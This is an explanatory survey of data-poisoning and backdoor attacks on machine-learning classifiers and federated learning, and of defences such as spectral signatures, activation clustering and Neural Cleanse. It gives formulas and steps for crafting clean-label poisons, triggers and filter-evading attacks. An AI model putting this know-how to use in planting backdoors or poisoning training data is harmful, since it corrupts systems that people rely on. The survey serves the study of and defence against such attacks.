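# Clean-label and federated-learning poisoning: why earlier defences fail

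## How poisoning works and what a defence has to assume

In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

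Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. In 2016, it took Twitter users less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its filter. In another case, someone submitted near-identical ransomware samples to a virus-sharing platform until the VirusTotal service misclassified the whole family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is otherwise hard to carry out, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

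Early defenders could inspect the dataset for wrong labels and odd examples. Two later developments made this less effective. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a label that a human would call correct. In federated learning, many separate devices or institutions train one shared model without sharing their data, so the defender has no dataset to inspect.

### Training, features and gradients

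Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the standard notation. A neural network is a function f(x, Θ) = y, where x is the input, y the output and Θ a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. A training example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from that label, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the dataset D small:

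L(D, Θ) = (1/|D|) · Σ ℓ(y, f(x, Θ))

The search uses the gradient ∇L, which lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves all parameters slightly in the opposite direction, Θ ← Θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. Since the loss is an average over examples, so is the gradient. Every example therefore pushes the parameters towards values that would lower its own loss, and the formula does not distinguish malicious examples from honest ones.

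A network processes its input in layers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of some hundred papers on poisoning, divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns the raw input into a vector of numbers, and a final classification layer, which assigns a class to that vector. These vectors make up the feature space. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the model's predicted class changes. In fine-tuning, the developer takes an extractor that someone else has trained, freezes it and trains only the last layer. An attacker who has a copy of the same extractor can therefore calculate in advance exactly where a poisoned example will be in the feature space.

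A crude road-sign classifier with a single feature shows how a few examples can move a boundary. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. Nine speed-limit signs have the feature value 2 and nine stop signs have the value 8, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker adds one image with the value 12 and labels it a speed limit. The speed-limit average rises to 3, the boundary moves to 5.5, and a stop sign at 5.3 is now classified as a speed limit. A neural network does not average its classes like this, but an example that fits badly tends to produce a large gradient, which has much the same effect. The poison in this example is easy to catch because its label is wrong and its value is far from that of every other image labelled a speed limit.

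Attackers need not guess where to put their poisons. Cinà and colleagues write the choice as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L(V, θ′) over δ, where θ′ minimises L(D ∪ P(δ), θ)

Here P(δ) is the set of poisoned examples after the attacker has altered them by δ, and V is a set of clean examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training on the clean data D plus the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts δ so that this training produces a model that fails on V. For a large network this takes a great deal of computation, because each change to δ changes the model that training would produce, so practical attacks rely on approximations.

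### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

The outer objective depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to make the model useless tries to raise its error on ordinary inputs. Defenders usually notice the drop in accuracy. Cinà and colleagues also doubted in 2022 that this was practical against deep networks, because the published clean-label attempts had to alter a large fraction of the training set.

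Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. For example, the model misclassifies one particular stop sign but classifies the rest correctly. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. In the standard example, the attacker pastes a small coloured square onto some training images and relabels them "dog", and the trained model then labels any image with the square "dog". A backdoor attacker therefore has to influence both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use.

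A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and controls. An attacker who controls labels can mount a dirty-label attack by assigning wrong labels to the poisoned examples. Attackers often lack that control. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it malicious or benign. Vassilev and colleagues therefore regard clean-label poisoning as the more realistic assumption. An attacker may also be able to alter inputs, within a limit on how visible the changes are, and control some share of the dataset. If a customer outsources training to the attacker, the attacker controls the whole process.

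Attackers also vary widely in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the data, the architecture and the training settings, while a black-box attacker typically builds poisons against a substitute model and hopes they also work on the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. It is the most important test of a security claim, because defenders can seldom count on keeping their methods secret.

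A threat model should also state what the defender can access and control, though papers often give this little attention. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defence may need: the training data, a separate set of examples known to be clean, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. If any one of these is unavailable, entire classes of defence stop working.

Three numbers recur in the experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so 500 poisons make a rate of 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. If the poisoned model classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. A routine accuracy check won't reveal the poisoning if a model trained without poison scores about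 the same. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the attacker puts the trigger on the 9,000 test images outside the chosen class and the model assigns 8,100 of them to that class, the rate is 90%.

In targeted poisoning, by contrast, each attempt typically involves a fresh set of poisons, a fresh training run and one target image, so a 60% success rate means that 60 of 100 such runs fooled the model about their target. The two kinds of percentage are not directly comparable. Attacks can also succeed at a low poisoning rate. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to attack web-scale datasets.

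### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google for models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats one round many times:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w.
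2. Each client k splits its own nₖ examples into small batches and takes a gradient step on each, usually going through its data several times. It ends with its own version of the parameters, wₖ.
3. The client sends the result back. It may equally send the difference Δₖ = wₖ − w, the update.
4. The server takes the average, w ← Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ, where n is the number of examples that these clients hold between them.

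The formula in the last step is the aggregation rule. *FastSecAgg* (2020) uses a simpler version in which every client counts equally, w ← w + (1/m) · Σ Δₖ for m clients. Federated averaging and its variants were still among the most popular algorithms in practice in 2024, according to *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review by Daly, Eichner and colleagues. By then, Google, Apple and Meta all had production systems. Google has trained next-word prediction for its phone keyboard this way.

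Averaging client updates gives no protection against a client that lies. If nine of ten equally weighted clients send +1 for a parameter and the tenth sends −19, the average is −1 and the model moves backwards. This is model poisoning, in which a client sends a manipulated update directly, whether or not it also trains on poisoned data. A client that may send any update, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client. When the average is weighted by the number of examples each client holds, the server also relies on clients to report that number themselves.

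Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with a statistic that is harder to skew, but they have difficulty with non-IID client data, meaning that the clients' datasets differ in distribution. McMahan and colleagues counted this among the defining properties of federated learning. One person's messages do not resemble the population's, and the loss on one phone can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Updates from honest clients therefore disagree, sometimes strongly, and an unusual update may come from an attacker or from someone who writes in a minority language.

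Systems differ in what the server can see. In the basic design, it receives every client's update and can compare them, but it doesn't receive the examples or their labels. The updates still leak information about the examples. Bonawitz and colleagues observed that in common text models some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of a raw update reveal which words the user typed. For images, the evidence conflicts. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found it improbable that a server that follows the protocol could reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised systems, even when a client trains on one image at a time. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report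 that a purely passive observer recovers 94–100% of ImageNet photographs, including their labels, from batches of up to 128.

Valadi et al.'s attack searches for images whose gradient matches the observed one. The 2026 attack instead solves for the images in closed form from a single gradient, before any of the repeated local steps that federated averaging adds, so it would be rash to assume the higher figure holds for deployed systems. In any case, a server that rebuilt its users' photographs to check them for poison would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

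Many systems close the leak with secure aggregation, which lets the defender see even less. In the scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is all the server needs to compute an average. The server can no longer tell which client sent what. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that such protocols cannot force clients to submit well-formed inputs. Five years later, Daly and colleagues still described verifying client-side work as difficult. A malicious client, meanwhile, sees the full model in every round it joins. It also knows its own update, so it often knows more about individual contributions than the defender does.

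### The trace an attack must leave

Filters for training data assume that poisoned examples look different from ordinary ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this assumption cannot hold in general for backdoors. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels alone. Models trained on the altered collection leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The pictures were fairly plausible and the labels were right, so a filter had no clear grounds for removing them. They then showed that an attacker need not change the data at all, because ordinary ImageNet models already lean towards "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to another picture. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, a defence cannot distinguish a trigger from any other feature the model has learned.

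This argument rests on demonstrations on images, and a defender who knows something about the data might still do better. It does explain a pattern in the defences that Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space, but an adaptive attacker can make them overlap. Others assume a small or simple trigger, but a trigger can be a hat, which is neither. A third group assumes that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples, but suitably designed clean-label poison does. Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a given prediction, need the model to generalise well from common features alone, but real datasets contain many rare features that matter.

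Their own proposal also rests on an explicit assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set includes one more of them. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 set in which 1% of the images had a red square. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and that a defence would then have no reason to flag the trigger first. This is a reasonable argument for the definition, but an attacker may accept a weaker trigger that still works.

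Federated defences work the same way, but they screen updates instead of examples. Most robust aggregation rules try to identify and exclude malicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues note that a motivated attacker can get past these rules by adding the defender's criterion as a constraint when computing the malicious update. Some attacks leave traces such as a wrong label, an outlying feature vector, a drop in accuracy or an update far from the others, while other attacks avoid them. Evaluating a defence therefore requires identifying which trace its designers assume an attack must leave.

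## Up to 2019: wrong labels, outliers and the first defences

The simplest dirty-label attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some labels but not the inputs, for example by marking spam emails as legitimate. An attacker who can change only a few labels has to choose them carefully. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert treated this choice as an optimisation problem, searching for the flips that would most increase the error of a support vector machine. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only training points on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect the boundary's position, so flipping a few well-chosen labels can move it.

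Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, altered the input as well as the label. Their attack builds one poison at a time:

1. Copy a training example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the support vector machine with this example included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the example would most increase the loss on a separate validation set.
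4. Move the example a small step in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The third step is feasible because the trained boundary changes smoothly as one point moves, provided that the same points stay on the margin. The attacker can therefore calculate how the boundary will respond instead of trying every position. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with only 100 training images per test. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping the label alone did. As the poison grew stronger, a copied 7 with the label "1" gradually straightened at the bottom until it resembled a 1, which made its label look less wrong.

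### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a network with a backdoor can pass a routine accuracy check. The paper assumed that the victim outsources training to the attacker, but its attacks mainly worked by poisoning the data with extra copies of training images that had a trigger added and the label changed.

On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel to make the network misclassify one digit as another, and tried all 90 such pairs. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. In a variant where the trigger made the network classify every digit as the next one up, the attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

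Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detector labelled 90–94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87–90%, against 90% for a model trained on clean data. When the trigger was the bomb, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

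The backdoor partly survived retraining. When a user retrained the last layers of the US model on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues traced the drop to three groups of neurons in the US model's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Defenders could also look for these neurons.

### Distance and loss

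Before defenders looked inside networks, they filtered the training data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes these filters in a common form. Each filter scores every example by how unusual it is, and the defender discards the highest-scoring examples before training.

The simplest score is the distance from the class centre, ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average of the inputs labelled y. Suppose the one-feature road-sign classifier has nine speed-limit signs with the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and nine stop signs with the values 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. The boundary is again at 5, halfway between the averages of 2 and 8. The attacker relabels a stop sign with the value 8 as a speed limit. The speed-limit average rises to 2.6 and the stop average stays at 8, so the boundary moves to 5.3 and a stop sign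 at 5.2 is now classified as a speed limit.

The defender discards every example more than 3 away from the centre of its labelled class. The flipped sign is 5.4 away from the speed-limit centre at 2.6, while no honest speed-limit sign is more than 1.6 away, so the filter removes only the flipped sign and the boundary returns to 5. The filter works only when the poison lies far from the other examples with its label. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

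Another score is the loss ℓ(y, f(x, Θ)) under a model the defender trained on trusted examples. In the road-sign case, a trusted model with its boundary at 5 classifies the sign at 8 as a stop sign, so the label "speed limit" produces a high loss. The filter catches a poison only if its label disagrees with the trusted model's prediction.

Collecting enough trusted examples can be difficult. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) note that some earlier backdoor defences required 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for MNIST, whose whole training set contains 60,000. A defender without trusted data can calculate each example's loss under a model trained on the full, possibly poisoned dataset. But a network that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so their loss may be low.

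### Traces inside the network

Two defences from 2018 avoid the need for trusted data by training the network on everything and then examining its feature space. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proceed class by class:

1. Calculate the feature vector R(x) of every example with a given label, and subtract the average R̂ of these vectors.
2. Find the top singular vector v of the centred features, which is the direction in which they vary most.
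3. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection on that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects.
5. Train a new network on what remains.

If the class "bird" contains 5,000 birds and 250 planes with a trigger, the features form two groups. When these groups are far enough apart, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one to the other, and the planes get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the poisons separate from the clean examples if

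‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average feature vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisons' share of the class. With ε at 5%, the guarantee requires a gap of about 11σ between the averages. At 1%, it requires about 24σ. Tran and colleagues did not try to make the constants tight, so the method may work with smaller gaps. Still, an attacker can avoid meeting the guarantee's condition by using fewer poisons or by bringing their features closer to those of the target class.

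The experiments used CIFAR-10 and BadNets-style poisons, with triggers such as a single pixel or a small cross. In the hardest reported case, planes labelled as birds, 250 poisons gave an attack success rate of 74.2%. The filter missed 57 of them, but after filtering and retraining the rate fell to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. In most other cases the filter missed fewer than ten poisons, often none. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary images vary too much for the trigger to stand out.

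Tran and colleagues attributed the strong signal to the changed label. A network has to recognise the trigger to label a plane "bird", so training amplifies the trigger in the features. That explanation does not cover poisons with correct labels, and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter found none of its correctly labelled poisons for most pairs of classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) nevertheless adapts the filter to models of program code, where the backdoors it studies reached a 100% attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 1%.

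Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, looks for two groups within a class instead of one direction. The defender collects the outputs of the last hidden layer for all examples in a class, compresses them to about ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" activates features of both stop signs and the sticker, while a real speed-limit sign activates neither. The poisoned class therefore contains two groups that the network classifies using different features.

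K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- Retrain without one cluster and use the new model to classify its members. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poisoned.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Poison should form a small cluster, while a clean class should split more evenly.
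- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters separate.

Retraining worked best. It distinguished all the poisoned clusters from the clean ones in the comparison, although it requires an extra training run. The other two tests, cluster size and silhouette score, were less reliable. A poisoned class of warning signs split almost the same way (29% to 71%) as a clean class of handwritten 4s (30% to 70%), and the silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison.

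Chen and colleagues' clustering was nearly perfect on the attacks they tried. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It found every poisoned example in a traffic-sign dataset and in a set of film reviews where the trigger was the word "travelerthehorse". It also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to make the clean examples more varied.

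*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did remove poisons with single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so the result probably depends on the network and the statistic as well as the trigger. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might try to design poisons that produce activations similar to those of clean examples of the target class. They saw no obvious way to do this without losing the convenience of a simple trigger, but they called for further work.

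Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does not need the training data at all. It examines the finished model, using a modest set of clean inputs. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that sends every input to t:

minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁ over m and p, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The mask m marks which pixels to replace, and p contains their new values. The first term favours patterns that make the model classify the clean inputs x as t, the second penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between them. To make a model without a backdoor classify every road sign as a speed limit, the defender would normally have to change much of each image. If the model has a BadNets-style trigger that works on all signs, a small square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes across classes and flags any class whose mask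 is unusually small.

An attacker can avoid leaving a small pattern that works on every input. A large or diffuse trigger requires a large mask. Some backdoors work only on inputs from one source class. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on warning signs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes these source-specific backdoors as stealthier than those that work on any input. For them, there may be no small pattern that sends every input to the target class.

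### Poisons that satisfy the filter

All of these defences did well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade such defences, still in the classical setting where the attacker assigns the labels and the defender can inspect the whole dataset.

In the road-sign example, the filter discards anything more than 3 away from its class centre. Instead of flipping a label, the attacker can add three new images with the value 5 and the label "speed limit". The speed-limit average rises to 2.75, so the poisons are 2.25 from their centre and pass the filter. The boundary moves to 5.375, slightly further than the flipped sign had moved it before the filter removed that sign.

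Koh and colleagues did the same in thousands of dimensions. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean set. The defender discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trained a linear support vector machine on the rest. The attacker solved the usual nested optimisation problem, but added the defender's rule as a constraint:

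maximise L(D_test, θ′) over P, subject to P ⊆ F

Here θ′ is again the model trained on the clean data plus the poisons P, and F is the set of all examples that pass the filter.

They tested five filters separately and required each attack to raise the error against all of them. Two of the filters, distance and slab, depend on class centres. A few poisoned points can hardly move a centre, so the region F that these filters permit stays almost fixed. One of the three attacks repeatedly moves the poisoned points in the direction that most increases the test loss, then shifts any that have left F back to the nearest permitted point.

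The other three filters are more sensitive to individual examples. One discards examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, another those outside the main directions in which the data vary, and the last those with a high loss under a model trained on the full dataset. An attacker can evade all three by placing many poisons at almost the same point. Each poison then has close neighbours, the main directions tend to shift to include the group, and training strongly favours a model that fits it. Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines with two classes and a fixed, convex permitted region, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

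With 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. None of the earlier attacks tested got past the filters. The new attacks were less effective on images. One of them raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to only 8%. It had almost no effect on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, as a certificate that Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017 had predicted.

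The experiments also showed that stronger regularisation sometimes made the model more vulnerable. Regularisation is a penalty during training that limits how much any one example can change the model, so it is often assumed to be a defence. But it also made the model less able to fit the few poisons, which therefore continued to influence the decision boundary.

These results show that good performance against older attacks is little evidence that a filter will work against an attacker who can guess its rule. They apply to linear classifiers and to attacks on overall accuracy, so they do not show that spectral signatures or activation clustering fail against backdoors. The attacker also knew a great deal. The filters were automatic, and a person could have become suspicious on reading a poisoned Enron email, which was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

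### The same problem in regression

More recent work finds a similar weakness in regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker two goals, to cause damage and to avoid detection:

maximise α · L(V, w′) − (1 − α) · R

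L(V, w′) is the error of the poisoned model w′ on clean validation data V, and R is the risk of detection. The attacker ignores detection at α = 1 and gives stealth most of the weight at α = 0.1. To calculate R, the attacker draws two lines parallel to the regression line for clean data, one above it and one below, at the typical distance of clean points from that line. R is the product of the poisons' losses relative to the two lines. Minimising R moves the poisons towards one of the lines, where their errors resemble those of clean points. The attacker knows the data and the model but not which defence the victim will use.

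Three of the defences look for large errors or gradients. TRIM fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits on those and repeats. SEVER applies a spectral test, much like that of Tran and colleagues, to each example's gradient. Proda trains models on many random groups of examples, refits each one on the examples it predicts best, and keeps the model with the lowest error.

On four datasets, including loan interest rates and Boston house prices, these defences generally helped when there were few poisons and did worse as the number grew. In the stealthiest setting, most of the defences tested made predictions worse than no defence at all, because they discarded honest examples and kept poisons. This happens because enough poison pulls the regression line towards itself, leaving honest points with the larger errors. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisons at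 a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given their exact number. Stealthier poisons do less damage to an undefended model, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that high poisoning rates are realistic when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. It rejects points that lie too many predicted standard deviations from the predicted value. When poisons follow a different pattern from the clean data, the estimated variance grows, so the defence accepts a wider band of points and is less likely to discard clean ones. BayesClean needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. It performed about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them above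 about 20–30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a rival method that uses a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston data. On neural networks, the defences, including BayesClean, sometimes left the model performing worse than it did with no defence.

The attacker in these experiments did not design poisons against BayesClean. An adaptive attacker could try to add BayesClean's band of accepted values to the optimisation as a constraint, as Koh and colleagues did with the earlier filters.

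## 2017 to 2022: attacks that keep every label correct

In BadNets and the filter-evading attacks of Koh and colleagues, the attacker can assign labels. From 2017 onwards, researchers showed that an attacker without that control can still do harm. A person labels a picture by what it shows, but the last layer of the network receives only the picture's feature vector, and pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can move that vector a long way.

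### Feature collision

In 2017, Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that separates dogs from fish. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training example would alter the model's answer on a given input, and reached a success rate of 57%. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reached 100% on the same task with a simpler method called feature collision. The attacker picks a target t, which is the image the model should get wrong, and a base b, which is an ordinary image from the class the model should wrongly choose. The poison p is the solution to

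p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of x. ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space, so minimising it gives the last layer similar inputs for both. ‖x − b‖² is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels, and minimising it keeps the poison looking like the base to a person. β sets the balance between the two terms. If β is too large, the poison hardly differs from the base and its features stay close to the base's. If β is too small, the features match the target's but the picture starts to look odd.

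A classifier with a single feature shows why this works. The training dogs have values between −2.5 and −1.5, and the training fish have values between 1.5 and 2.5. The boundary lies halfway between the nearest dog and the nearest fish, at 0. The model correctly classifies the target, a fish with the value 1 that is not in the training set. The attacker takes a dog photograph with the value −2 and adjusts its pixels until its value is 1. It still looks like a dog, so it gets the label "dog". After retraining, the nearest dog is at 1 and the nearest fish is at 1.5, so the boundary moves to 1.25. The model now classifies the target as a dog but still classifies every training fish correctly, so a routine accuracy check shows nothing unusual.

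The attack depends on the model fitting every training example. If a classifier instead put its boundary halfway between the class averages, the poison would barely move it. With nine dogs averaging −2 and one poison at 1, the dog average rises only to −1.7, the boundary moves to 0.15, and the target is still classified as a fish.

Shafahi and colleagues' victim model fit every training example. It used a frozen feature extractor and retrained only the last layer, which had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, one of them the poison. They ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, once each, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. They acknowledged that a 100% success rate is not possible in general and attributed theirs to the large number of weights.

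The attack was much harder when the victim retrained all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 network classify an airplane as a frog with a single poisoned frog image, and failed. Retraining changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features returned to those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed close to those of other airplanes. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved. To keep the features of poison and target close, the researchers made poisons from many different base images and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, they made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts.

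Feature collision requires a copy of the victim's feature extractor and works best if that extractor stays fixed. It also leaves a poison labelled "dog" surrounded by fish images in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes checking each example's label against those of its neighbours.

### Surrounding the target

Two networks trained on the same images produce different feature vectors, so a poison that matches the target in one network may not match it in another. Suppose that in the victim's network the poisoned dog has the value 0.6, the target fish has the value 1.2, and the nearest training fish is still at 1.5. The new boundary is then at 1.05, so the target is still classified as a fish.

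Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dealt with this by surrounding the target instead of matching it. If the attacker has two poisoned dogs, at 0.6 and 1.4, then any boundary that puts both on the dog side must put the target at 1.2 there too. In more dimensions, the condition is that the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors:

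φ(t) = Σ cⱼ φ(pⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

The set of all weighted averages of the poisons is called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. Zhu and colleagues prove that having the target inside this polytope is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that any linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to one class also assigns the target to it. The region that a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it also contains the line between them. If it contains all the poisons, it therefore contains every weighted average of them, including any target inside the polytope. If the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from the poisons.

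The proof applies to the victim's feature space, which the attacker cannot see. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained 18 substitute networks and searched for poisons that came close to surrounding the target in all of them, while changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, so that each calculation used a slightly different network. They let the weights cⱼ differ between networks, which made the condition easier to satisfy.

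In their main test, the victim retrained only the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Five of the images (1%) were poisoned ships, and each target was a frog. Zhu and colleagues tried 50 targets against eight architectures, two of which were not among the substitutes. Convex Polytope succeeded in about half or more of its attempts against most architectures, while feature collision never exceeded 50% against any. When the victim retrained all the layers, surrounding the target in the last layer alone almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on architectures that the attacker had used as substitutes. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes, remained very difficult to attack.

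Convex Polytope stops pulling the target inwards once it is inside the polytope. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at 1/k for k poisons, so that the average of the poisons has to match the target:

minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

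The sum over i runs over the substitute networks, and the denominator stops a network with large feature values from dominating the result. The attacker no longer has to search for the weights, a step that had taken most of the computing time. In the setup with 18 substitutes, the time to make five poisons fell from 1,002 minutes to 47.

In a shorter run of the same test, the average success rate rose from 28% with three poisons among the 500 images to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, the rate dropped to 4.5% when the attacker could change each pixel by only 1% of its range. When the attacker trained the substitutes on images that the victim's extractor had never seen, Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope each succeeded only 20–25% of the time. The polytope attacks removed the need for a copy of the victim's network, but they still worked much better when the attacker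 had the victim's training data.

Aghakhani and colleagues also considered that an attacker may know which object the system will see but not the exact photograph. They averaged the features of five photographs of the same car from different angles and aimed the poisons at that average. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on photographs from other angles, more often than when it used a single photograph. It still needed only five poisons.

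### Training from scratch

Polytope attacks assume that the victim starts from a trained feature extractor, which the attacker can imitate. If the victim instead trains from random starting values, the attacker faces the full nested optimisation problem, which researchers had generally considered intractable for deep networks.

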